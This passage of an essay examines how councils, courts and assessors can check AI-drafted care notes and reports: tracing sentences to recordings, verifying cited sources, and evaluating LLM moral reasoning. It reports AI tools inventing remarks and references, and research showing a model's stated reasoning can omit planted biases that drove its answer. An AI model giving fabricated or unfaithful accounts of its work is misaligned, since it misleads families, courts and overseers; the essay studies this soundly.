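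These are shares of products, not of notes. If each product wrote one note per conversation, there were 40 notes, and the nine products (45%) that fabricated something did so in 9 to 18 of them. Either number is worrying, but two scripted conversations are a small sample, and the results apply to products available up to summer 2025. Medical notes also differ from care assessments.

The Ontario figures also lack a comparison with what a busy doctor would have written unaided. Imogen Parker makes the same point about social work, where the tools' notes may be as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better. A council could test this by recording some visits with consent, having the worker write notes as usual, and asking a reviewer to check the worker's notes and the AI tool's against the audio, listing the errors and omissions in each.

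Even a low rate of serious inventions would affect many people. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counts more than 1.2 million meetings that its tool summarised for probation staff in under ten months. If one summary in a thousand contained a serious invention, that would be about 1,200 records. The early results the ministry has shown for its probation pilot are time savings and staff ratings, which don't measure how many summaries contained serious inventions.

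### When nobody has kept the audio

A dispute over what someone said takes minutes to settle while a recording exists, but some tools delete their recordings within 30 days by default. In September 2026, Lefley argued that this deletion could undermine family courts. Suppose a council applies to take a child into care, and part of its evidence of harm is a note that the mother expressed suicidal thoughts. She says she never did. Without the audio, the court has no authoritative way to tell whether the tool invented the remark. Lefley also warns that a parent who did say it could blame the tool, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise. This advantage to dishonest people is known as the liar's dividend.

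Lefley's description of the court as "hamstrung" is a little strong, because family courts can still hear both the parent and the social worker and decide whom to believe, as they did before anyone recorded home visits. But handwritten notes came from someone who heard the conversation and could answer questions about what she wrote. A worker who used an AI draft may not remember a remark in it, or may remember it only from the draft. Mondaq's *AI Transcription* makes a similar point about business meetings, where a dispute may begin months or years later, when the AI-generated record is the only one left and is difficult to disprove.

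A retention period of 30 days is short for a care case, and so is Dumfries and Galloway's 90. In the Cornwall case, about five months passed between the court's findings of abuse and the hearing on where the children should live. Lefley thinks it unrealistic to expect the companies that sell these tools to redesign them. The retention period may be easier to change than gap filling, since Morgan says his council can set it itself.

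Organisations have good reasons to delete recordings. UK data protection law requires them to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. A recording made in someone's home is likely to include children, visitors and matters unrelated to the assessment. Goodwin Procter's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), which concerns US law, warns that durable, searchable transcripts can become subject to disclosure in ways that informal notes rarely do. Some services also train their models on uploaded audio, according to Loughborough University's *AI transcription tools*. In an experiment by Meers's team, carers read about a care needs assessment with either handwritten or AI notes. They rated the AI version higher on transparency but lower on privacy and confidentiality, even when a social worker checked the summary. If councils kept every recording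 for years, more people might reasonably refuse to be recorded.

Storage space is a weaker objection. An hour of audio takes up about 29 megabytes at 64 kilobits a second, which is adequate for speech. If all 1.2 million probation meetings had lasted an hour, the recordings would need about 35 terabytes, which a few hard drives can hold. Controlling who can listen to the recordings would cost more than storing them.

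Criminal justice already treats the recording as the original. The Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) describes recording a witness interview first and making the transcript from the recording. The joint operating procedure of the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stresses keeping the original audio when AI does the transcribing. The transcript can then be checked independently against the audio, but somebody has to ask for the check. The speech scientist Lauren Harrington, in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, notes that an officer's version of what is on a recording may go into evidence simply because nobody contests it.

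A family court case can have consequences as serious as those of a criminal case, so the same practice makes sense for any meeting that may become evidence in care proceedings. Councils needn't extend it to every home visit. They could delete routine recordings on the usual schedule but keep a recording once someone disputes the record or proceedings look likely, and tell people at the start that it may be kept. People can only dispute a record they have seen, so the worker would have to send them the note well before the deletion date.

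If a council deletes its own recording, the parent may hold the only one, and the council would find it hard to dispute an extract the parent has chosen. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that parents record professionals partly because they distrust social workers' notes or never received any. The Family Justice Council suggests considering open recording instead.

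### Tracing each sentence to its source

Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer who advises police chiefs in Massachusetts, asks whether an officer can explain how every statement got into an AI-assisted report. His question appears in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, and it suits care assessments equally well. An assessor can prepare an answer as follows:

1. Mark every sentence in the draft that states a fact about the person, including facts inside the analysis.
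2. Beside each one, write its place in the record, such as a page of a letter or a time in a recording.
3. Sort it as *supported* if the record contains it, *inferred* if it follows from something there, and *absent* if neither is true.
4. Keep supported sentences. For an inference, add what it rests on, or remove it if it doesn't hold. Delete absent sentences or go back and ask.

Suppose Mrs Hale's assessor returns to ask about meals, and this time records the visit with Mrs Hale's agreement. The tool's draft includes five sentences about Mrs Hale, which the assessor traces to the recording.

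| Sentence in the draft | Place in the record | Sorted as | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hale has porridge for breakfast and a ready meal in the evening. | 03:10, "Porridge first thing, then one of them ready meals at night" | Supported | Keeps it |
| She has difficulty lifting a full saucepan. | 04:05, "I don't do potatoes now, the pan's that heavy with the water in" | Inferred | Keeps it and adds the remark about potatoes |
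| She has lost her appetite. | 05:30, "I can't be bothered cooking for one" | Inferred | Replaces it with what she said |
| She feels she does not want to go on. | 07:40, transcript: "I don't want to go on"; audio: "I don't want to go in" | Absent | Deletes it and corrects the transcript |
| She has no difficulty swallowing. | None; nobody asked | Absent | Phones to ask |

Few people would object to the inference about the saucepan. The one about appetite is weaker, because someone who can't be bothered to cook may still enjoy eating. It would also lead the next reader to look for an illness, when the problem seems to be that Mrs Hale lacks company at dinner.

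The sentence about not wanting to go on shows why a transcript is sometimes not enough. Mrs Hale was talking about a care home while the kettle boiled, and the software got one vowel wrong. An assessor who checked only the transcript would have classed the sentence as supported and perhaps reported a suicide risk. For any sentence that could change the decision, an assessor should listen to the audio, including the half minute before and after it.

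No passage in the record matches the sentence about swallowing, though it reads like a routine finding. A denial is grounded only if someone asked the person about the subject or she raised it herself.

Tracing statements from the draft back to the record cannot find what the draft left out. At 09:15 Mrs Hale mentioned that her daughter was starting a new job and might have to stop coming on Fridays, but the draft omitted this. The assessor therefore also has to read the whole record and check that the assessment includes each important point. Neither check tests whether a fact has the right weight, so the doll in the Victorian report would have passed both. Imogen Parker also warns that slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy.

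Checking takes time, and some of the social workers in the Ada study checked so closely, line by line, that they saved none. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Simon Thorne accepts that checking uses up part of the time saved, but considers it necessary in criminal cases. He adds that a surface check is a weaker safeguard than comparing the text with the evidence. An assessor who cannot trace everything should start with sentences about harm or risk, then check denials, quotations, names, dates and anything else the recommendation depends on. Morgan says a worker can shorten the search by asking Magic Notes to pull out what a particular person said about a subject. The worker should still read that part of the transcript, since the tool's answer could be wrong too.

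The assessor should finish checking before the audio is due to be deleted, and save the times and quoted words with the assessment. If Mrs Hale's daughter reads a copy that still includes the line about not wanting to go on, and objects six weeks later, a tool that deletes audio after 30 days will no longer have the recording of the care home and the kettle.

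## Checking the rules, decisions and studies that an assessment cites

A recording can settle what Mrs Hale said about her meals, but not whether the council's falls policy calls for a home safety visit after two falls, as the first draft of her assessment stated. The assessor has to open the policy. For this and any other rule, court decision or study that an assessment cites, the check has three steps:

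1. **Does the source exist?** Find it, and make sure that the title, author, date and number all lead to the same document.
2. **Does it say what the assessment claims?** Read the passage, and enough around it to notice exceptions.
3. **Does it apply to this case?** Compare the people, circumstances and dates it covers with those in the assessment.

Software can do nearly all of the first step and some of the second, but the third needs someone who knows the case and the institution.

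### Whether the source exists

The British Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child in a letter that cited a document that appears never to have existed. She said she had suffered a forced marriage as a minor, rape and severe violence, and feared that her husband, whom she described as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the letter cited a July 2021 "country policy and information note" on Morocco to show that the country offered women in her circumstances enough protection. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)* (2026) explains that one of the department's own teams drafts these notes, mainly for the officials who make or defend asylum decisions.

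The first judge to hear her appeal also relied on the note. The error emerged only when the case reached the Upper Tribunal (Betty de G., 2026, *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*). Nobody could find the note in the public archives, and the Home Office's specialist team could not confirm that it had ever existed. In a decision of 14 July 2026, the tribunal judge compared using the note to using false evidence and found a procedural irregularity. The judge thought the letter had features consistent with AI use, but said that nobody had yet proved this. The Home Office eventually produced a different, internal note, which the tribunal had never seen and which did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her situation. At the end of July her claim was still undecided.

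The Home Office writes these notes itself, so an official could have looked for this one among its publications. An official and a judge both missed the error, probably because the reference named the right kind of document, the right country and a plausible month. Since July 2025, all asylum decision-makers have had an AI tool for searching country policy. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, reports that the tool writes new text instead of retrieving existing text, and that this text goes through no quality check. No evidence so far connects the tool to the Moroccan case, but an official who uses it has the same reason to open every note it mentions.

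In March 2025, the municipality of Tromsø in northern Norway was consulting on a report that proposed closing schools. Journalists looked up the report's 18 sources and found that most did not exist. One researcher said he had never written the book that the report credited to him. The municipality admitted using AI and halted the process.

In August, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador received a 418-page, ten-year education plan with 110 recommendations. Two university professors had led the work. CBC News found at least 15 references in the plan to works that did not seem to exist. One was to a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, which the National Film Board said it had never made. A University of Victoria style guide contains the same entry as a made-up example of how to cite a film. Nobody has proved that AI supplied the reference, but a language model could easily do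 so, since its training text includes made-up references as well as real ones. The education department acknowledged a small number of possible errors and promised to correct the online version.

Software can run the first step on a whole report in minutes. It extracts each reference and looks it up in a library catalogue, a database of judgments or the council's list of policies. It then has to compare every detail, because an invented reference often includes real ones, such as a living professor's name alongside a plausible title. The barrister Matthew Lee welcomes such tools for obvious fabrications but doubts, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, that the problem has an easy technical fix.

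Asking a chatbot whether a source is real is a poor substitute for looking it up in a database. In 2023 a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT about a case it had made up for him, and it replied that the case existed. Models that search the web do better now, but a database lookup also leaves a link that the next reader can open.

The software will sometimes fail to find a real source, such as an old book or internal guidance. It should pass any reference it can't find to the author, who has to supply a copy of the source. An author who can't should remove the reference and whatever depends on it, even if nobody has proved that the source is invented.

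Authors should also check references that they think they found without AI. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations And Professional Liability* describes an immigration adviser who cited a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. He first denied using AI, then accepted that Google's AI-assisted search might have supplied the citation.

### Whether it says what the assessment claims

In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal court in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Most of the cases cited in his opinion were real, but it attributed quotations to some that do not contain them and misstated the outcomes of others. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught these errors. A lawyer for CorMedix listed them in a letter to the court, and Neals withdrew the opinion. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research.

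The following month, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order quoted words that are not in the law and relied on declarations that were not in the court record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate issued a corrected order with the same result. A law clerk had drafted the first order with the AI search tool Perplexity. Both judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the documents had gone out before their usual review.

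Software can catch an invented quotation by searching the source for the exact words. A paraphrase is harder to check, because it may share few words with the passage it reports, and one missing qualification can change the meaning. A language model can help by picking out the sentence meant to support the claim, as long as the author then reads that sentence in context.

According to the draft of Mrs Hale's assessment, two falls "call for" a home safety visit. Her assessor opens the falls policy and finds that staff should *offer* a visit after two falls within six months. Mrs Hale can refuse the offer, which matters because she doesn't want strangers in her house.

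English courts treat the first two steps as a duty. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister representing a homeless man in a claim against the council cited five cases that the council's lawyers could not find because they did not exist. The High Court held that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI-generated research against authoritative sources before they use it, even when someone else, such as a trainee, did the research for them.

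The duty also covers people without lawyers, as Recorder Howard (2026) held in *Re A, B, C, D*, a care case in Bournemouth about four children. A friend of their mother had asked the court to order an urgent assessment of herself as a carer. The judge could not find some of the cases she cited, and noticed that some of the legislation did not support her points. The advocates checked everything and agreed that four of the citations, or the propositions she drew from them, were wrong. The judge did not object to her using a public AI tool, and she had not meant to mislead anyone. But she had failed in her duty to ensure that cases are "genuine and provide authority for the proposition advanced", as the Court of Appeal had recently described it.

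According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives Client Confidentiality And Legal Privilege*, a legal representative who applies for judicial review in the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber must now sign a form confirming that every authority cited exists, can be found from the citation given and supports the point. A council or school could put the same statement above the signature on its assessments. Unlike a declaration of AI use, the statement would apply whatever tools the author had used.

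### Whether it applies to this case

The tribunal's form does not cover whether a cited rule or decision fits the facts. It hardly needs to in court, because the other side can object if it doesn't fit. Most care and school assessments have no opposing lawyer, so the assessor and her manager have to raise the objection themselves.

Suppose the first page of the falls policy limits it to people who have gone to hospital after a fall. Mrs Hale never went, so the paragraph about two falls does not cover her. A long-serving council assessor may know that the falls team will visit anyone over 75 if a social worker phones. Mrs Hale can then have the visit, but the assessment should not cite the policy as grounds for it.

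A language model given the whole policy would probably find the limit on the first page. It could not determine from the visit notes whether Mrs Hale had been to hospital, because they contain nothing about it, and the falls team's habit may not be written down anywhere. A good use of the model would be to list the policy's conditions so that the assessor can check whether each one holds.

In *Re A, B, C, D*, the mother's friend wanted an urgent viability assessment, a first look at whether someone could care for a child. Citing genuine authorities would not have got her one, because she was already partway through a full fostering assessment and Howard considered another viability assessment unnecessary. A person could see this only by knowing the case's history.

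A country note has a similar limit, because it describes conditions for groups of people. Even if the July 2021 note had existed and had said what the refusal letter claimed, the official would still have had to decide whether the Moroccan authorities would protect this woman from her husband. When an assessment cites a study, the assessor has to check who took part. If a trial found that exercise classes reduced falls among people who could travel to them, it is weak support for recommending a class to someone who rarely leaves home. The assessor also has to check dates, because a council may have replaced the version of a policy that the assessment cites.

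### When a false source leaves the conclusion standing

People whose sources turn out to be false often reply that the conclusion is still right. In *Ayinde*, the claimant's solicitors called the false citations "cosmetic errors". The court did not accept that, but a conclusion is sometimes right even when its sources are false.

The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two non-existent cases when it opposed appeals against extradition to Romania. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the errors came to light before the hearing, so Mr Justice Sweeting could disregard the two cases when he dismissed the appeals. The service said that AI had probably produced the references, but that the critical failing was that the lawyer had not properly checked the document. It reviewed 78 other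 cases linked to the same lawyer and found no concerns. That review was sensible even though the result stood, because an author who hasn't opened one source may not have opened the others.

A reader can test whether a conclusion depends on a source by removing the source, along with every statement that has no other support, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. In Mrs Hale's assessment, the neck alarm and the bath rail are still justified without the falls policy, because the reason for them is the hour she spent on the floor. A home safety visit that the draft recommended only because of the policy would need another reason.

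The Moroccan refusal does badly on this test. The missing note was the evidence that the claimant would have protection in Morocco, and the internal note the Home Office produced later did not replace it. She might still lose her claim on other evidence, but the letter gave her no sound reason for refusing it.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that refused to reopen the divorce and relied on two cases that do not exist. After the wife pointed this out on appeal, the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside in June 2025, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. The husband's position may have been right in law, but the appeal court had no genuine legal reasoning to review.

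Often only part of a conclusion depends on the false source. A municipality can cite falling pupil numbers or repair costs as grounds for closing a school, and its own records will support either reason. But a claim that pupils learn more in larger schools needs research. If that research turns out to be invented, the municipality may still be able to close the school to save money, but it can no longer tell parents that the closure will improve their children's education.

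Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. After the report came out in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had not written, on a subject outside her field. He found other invented references, and the report also attributed an invented quotation to a judge in a case about unlawful welfare debts. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

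Rudge was not persuaded, because the corrected report sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. This suggested to him that the original claim had never rested on any particular source. His objection is strong against the report's claims about law and research, but weaker against the defects Deloitte found in the computer system, because evidence for those should come from examining the system.

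The department could have settled much of the dispute by asking Deloitte which findings each recommendation depended on, and which of those findings had lost a source. An author who replaces a false reference with a real one should read the new source, along with any that disagree, before deciding whether to keep the sentence. Replacing the reference alone is not enough, because someone who searches for a study that agrees with a sentence will usually find one.

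## Whether sound-looking reasons show sound judgement

A person or a language model can settle on a recommendation first and produce reasons for it afterwards, just as an author can write a sentence and then search for a study that agrees with it. The facts and sources in an assessment may then all be accurate, even though its reasons did not influence the decision. To find out whether a model judges well, an evaluator can test its verdicts, its stated reasons, or the process that produced both.

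Verdicts are the easiest to test, because the evaluator needs only cases with agreed answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations concentrate on whether models match human judgements, and may therefore miss the reasoning that real use requires. Suppose an assessor correctly recommends a neck alarm for Mrs Hale, but only because she has confused Mrs Hale with another client. The assessor would pass a test of verdicts. Her stated reasons would reveal the mistake if they were her real reasons. Examining the process that led to her recommendation would settle whether her judgement was sound, but nobody can yet observe that process directly in a person or a large language model.

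### The argument for testing competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They argue that current tests cannot show that a model is morally competent, and propose tests that might.

Moral performance means giving morally acceptable answers, while moral competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them right. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper that draws this distinction, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. This is hard to deny, because people do it too. A trainee who copies her supervisor's recommendations performs as well as the supervisor until she gets a case with nothing to copy.

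Haas and colleagues also hold that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. This is only partly right, because when new cases closely resemble those already tested, a record of good results is more direct evidence than any finding about reasons. Competence matters more in unusual cases, and cases involving families are often unusual.

The argument centres on the facsimile problem. Nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. Models' training data also includes the standard test questions, with experts' answers and commentary, so a good answer to a famous dilemma is weak evidence of sound judgement. This is a reason for caution about familiar tests, but it doesn't show that models fail on new ones.

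Recent results are better than the sceptics expected. An earlier benchmark scored models' analyses of moral dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers, and even strong models met only about 60–75% of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out that the philosophers were listing what a good analysis should contain, which is a different task from writing one. When three leading models wrote such lists for 100 of the dilemmas, they covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had listed. Zhu and Lazar also had models rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. The average score for the models' original analyses then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, though more general criteria are also easier to meet.

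However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, covered 81% of the philosophers' points when it wrote a list but scored only 54% when it had to analyse the dilemmas. Listing considerations is evidently easy for almost any model. If an assessment mentions the child's wishes, the risks and the family's strengths, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone weighed them. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

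Another premise is that many considerations can bear on one case, and a small change can alter which of them matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the party and ignore the day. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) found that, in simulated workplace dilemmas, rewording alone could shift how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. This premise still holds, and it is the most useful one to evaluators because they can use it to decide what to vary.

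The last premise is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so no single answer key works for all of them, and the authors suggest that the world may need an international effort to write culturally specific tests. Assessors face a milder version of the problem, because law and policy set out which considerations count, though seldom how much. They face the full problem when a family disagrees with them about, for example, whether a ten-year-old may look after a baby.

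The proposed tests follow from these premises. Evaluators should write new questions that aren't in any model's training data, including some designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Evaluators should also repeat each scenario in different words and formats, and add or remove details, both morally relevant and irrelevant. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but the argument supports only the more modest conclusion that nobody has yet shown they are.

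### Similar ratings, different criteria

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that agree with experts also use similar criteria. The models rated news outlets, so any conclusion about courts or care is an inference.

The researchers gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, whose experts rate news sites by fixed rules. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and two models wrongly rejected about a third of them. The models were most likely to misjudge right-leaning outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable.

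The models then rated the outlets from their web addresses alone. On a 0-to-1 accuracy scale, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 instead of 0.79, so reading the page added little. This may still be sound judgement, because a media expert would also recognise many outlets by name. But a model has no prior information about Mrs Hale, and without her notes it can only describe a typical 81-year-old who lives alone. A council could run the same comparison by requesting one assessment with the notes and another with only her age and living situation. If both recommend the same support for the same reasons, the notes probably had little influence.

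Loru and colleagues compared the criteria used by one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 50 lay people to judge Italian outlets. Each chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, and judged outlets by reading the homepage and up to two articles. The comparison covers 27 outlets. The model and the people nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the model favoured openness about ownership, which people rarely chose. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

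Loru and colleagues suggest that the people probably reached their criteria by deliberating, while the model drew on associations between words. Their own results make this doubtful, because the lay people's ratings bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and it was the people who relied on style. The model's emphasis on ownership is closer to what professional fact-checkers do, although it also rejected 77% of the outlets that people thought reliable. The study does show that people and a model can agree on a first criterion, or on a verdict, and still disagree about the rest. It can't show which of them was exercising judgement, because the model ranked its criteria before it had read any of the outlet's pages, and a ranking is only a stated reason.

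### The claim that models do not judge

Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a scene, through memory, motives and reasoning, to noticing one's own errors and weighing values. They match each stage with something a model does instead. For example, a model receives text instead of seeing a room and the people in it, and predicts a probable word instead of weighing values. In their account, nothing in a model's word-by-word writing process separates true statements from false ones, and larger models only write more smoothly. An essay in Scientific American applies the idea to law, medicine and psychology, and concludes that a model "cannot do what judgment is fundamentally for".

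If that is right, a parenting assessment by a model contains no judgement at all, good or bad. There are three serious replies.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent text but think it rests on an unfair comparison. The comparison includes the human's body, history, colleagues and institutions, but leaves out the people who prompt the model, the documents it can search and the organisation that checks its output. People also mistake coincidence for cause, express too much confidence and invent respectable reasons for what they already wanted to do. When human judgement is reliable, it is often because of written records, hostile reviewers and procedures for finding mistakes. Telescopes and databases help people to know things without being able to see or remember. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore ask which operation an organisation has handed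 to the model, and who checks and answers for the result.

This reply answers the comparison, but it is not an endorsement of any particular model. It depends on the organisation having checks that work, and in Victoria the manager who reviewed the doll report approved it. Unlike a model, an assessor who rationalises was at least in the room, and it matters to a family that a court can question her about what she saw there. Cabitza and Colombo agree that a model bears no responsibility for what it writes.

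Another reply is that an institution may need only a tested record of good outputs. A council hiring an assessor judges her by her references and past work, without needing a theory of how her mind works. If a model's recommendations had turned out better than the staff's in a thousand comparable cases, refusing to use it on the theoretical ground that it has no beliefs would harm clients.

I find no answer to this where such a record exists.

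A tested record of good judgement is hard to get for child placements, because nobody finds out how a child would have fared in the home she didn't go to. Researchers can measure how often a model agrees with earlier assessors, but a model can score well by copying their mistakes. A family also needs reasons it can challenge, and a success rate doesn't provide them. A tested record may therefore be enough for predicting which clients will miss an appointment, but not for deciding where a child should live.

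The remaining reply is that saying a model "does not understand" predicts nothing unless the critic specifies how it will fail. Two managers who expect the same outputs from a model have no practical disagreement, even if only one of them thinks it understands. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do specify some failures. They write that a model, lacking tone of voice and facial expression, may take sarcasm for sincerity or treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. Such mistakes would matter if the model were assessing a transcript of a home visit. They acknowledge that newer models recognise sarcasm better, but say that these models usually remain below human level and do worse with noisy or culturally subtle conversation. A council can test for these failures in the model it plans to buy, and should repeat the test when the model changes.

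Other parts of the thesis can't be tested this way. One is the claim that plausible wording replaces evaluation even when the output is accurate. This is true of many readers, but if the claim is about the model's inner workings, an evaluator has nothing to look for.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, at the other end of the dispute, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. But he grants that they can easily justify any side of a problem, and he looks to coherence across many cases for evidence that their justifications reflect what drives their answers. That concession matters most to someone checking a single assessment, because a good argument for sending a child home is weak evidence if the model would have argued equally well for keeping her in care.

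### Putting critical questions to a justification

A checker can still find out whether the argument on the page holds. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, built a test on the work of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who catalogued common types of argument along with the critical questions that can defeat each one. An argument from expert opinion, for example, invites the question whether the expert works in the relevant field. The test has four steps:

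1. A model reads a moral dilemma with no agreed answer, and gives a verdict and its reasons.
2. A second model identifies the type of argument and adapts that type's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score whether the claims in the answers are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason for it.

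An argument from consequences and an argument from rules can both pass, because the test scores the defence and not the verdict.

The same method works on an assessment. In this invented case, Mr Lowe wants his four-year-old son Jamie to come home from foster care. The assessor's notes say:

> Contact 12/12, warm, J runs to him. Parenting course done March. Works nights Thurs–Sat, "my sister'll have him". Not met sister. J took 3 mths to settle w/ carers, sleeping through now.

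A model turns them into this:

> Jamie needs stability. Mr Lowe has shown consistent commitment by attending every contact session and completing a parenting course. Returning to his father's care at the end of the month would give Jamie the stability he needs.

The notes support both facts about Mr Lowe. The argument recommends an action because it would achieve a goal that someone values, which Walton calls value-based practical reasoning. It was much the commonest type in the study, at around 70% of the arguments. Its critical questions, adapted to Jamie, are roughly these:

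| Critical question | What the notes offer | Result for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is stability a goal worth pursuing here? | He took three months to settle | Holds |
| Would going home provide it? | A committed father who is out three nights a week, and a sister nobody has met | Not shown |
| Would another plan do it better? | His father is home from Sunday to Wednesday, so overnight stays are possible | The draft considers no other plan |
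| What harm could the move do? | He has only recently begun to sleep through | The draft doesn't mention it |
| Is it practical by the end of the month? | Only if someone assesses the sister first | Not shown |

Suppose the model answers the question about stability by writing that Mr Lowe "benefits from a supportive extended family who can care for Jamie during his working hours". Someone who judged the argument alone might accept this, but it is based on four words from Mr Lowe about a sister the assessor has never met. The assessor therefore has to answer the critical questions herself from the record and treat the model's answers as further statements to check. If she does, she will probably recommend meeting the sister and starting with overnight stays before anyone sets a date for Jamie's return.

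Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 dilemmas and scored 6,778 defences, of which 18.2% failed on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its defences and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, and together they produced about two thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0%. The defences were almost always relevant, and those that failed usually gave too little reason for the conclusion.

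Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "may", "might" and "could". Only 2.1% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. More often, a model weakened a claim under questioning but did not change its verdict. In Jamie's case, the defence might include the concession that his aunt "may be able to help" while the verdict still sends him home at the end of the month.

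A low score doesn't always mean bad reasoning, however, and some of Claude's failures may be justified caution. An assessor who realises that nobody has met the sister should make a weaker claim, and the scoring can't distinguish this from evasion. Haas and colleagues suggest pushing back on a model's answer to see whether the model changes it merely to please, but that requires a known right answer, which these dilemmas lack.

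The two judges were themselves among the nine language models under test. They agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the rest. GPT-5.4 judged Claude about as harshly as Claude judged itself, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the ranking. Llama's result is less reliable because it often did not follow the required answer format, and the judges scored some of those badly formatted answers.

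Henselmans and colleagues reasonably conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis fails on these dilemmas, since an imitation of reasoning should have broken down when someone questioned its steps. Their finding does not rule out a weaker form, in which a model argues well enough to defend whatever verdict it reaches. The assessor can test for this by asking the model for an equally thorough case against Jamie's return and putting the critical questions to that case too. If both cases hold up, the model's skill at defending them is no reason to prefer either, though the questions may still have drawn attention to the sister.

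### Whether the stated reasoning is the actual reasoning

Many models now write out working before they answer. Henselmans and colleagues tested this working separately from the justification that a user sees, for the eight models whose working they could score. The working scored slightly higher than the polished justification for every model, by 0.008 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 for answers to individual questions. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, because a model defending its working was given both texts, while a model defending its justification was given only the justification.

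The difference in content matters more for assessments. The working and the justification used different types of argument in a fifth to two fifths of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the working and 16% of the justifications. A single model did all the classifying, so inconsistent labelling may account for some of the mismatch. Even so, a model's working on Jamie might rest mainly on the value of growing up with his father, while the finished assessment justifies the recommendation by expected outcomes. Foster carers who challenged those predictions would then be disputing a reason that had little influence on the recommendation.

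A model's working is also an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. Henselmans and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers planted a bias in the prompt, and the model's written reasoning justified the biased answer without mentioning the bias. GPT-5.4 returns its working in encrypted form, so nobody outside OpenAI can examine it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supply summaries of their working, which can misrepresent it. Researchers can trace some causes of an answer inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important facts.

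People also have only limited access to their own reasoning. Cabitza and Colombo follow the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce, who argued that we infer what goes on in our minds from outward facts rather than observing it directly. An assessor's sincere account of why she recommended something may also be partly a reconstruction.

A model's explanation of its recommendation is therefore another piece of text to check, and the assessor shouldn't present it as an account of how the decision was made. She can still use it as an argument if she is willing to defend it as her own. When Mr Lowe asks why Jamie can't come home at the end of the month, she can tell him that he works three nights a week and that she hasn't met his sister, and he can respond by giving her his sister's phone number.

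## Testing models on full case files

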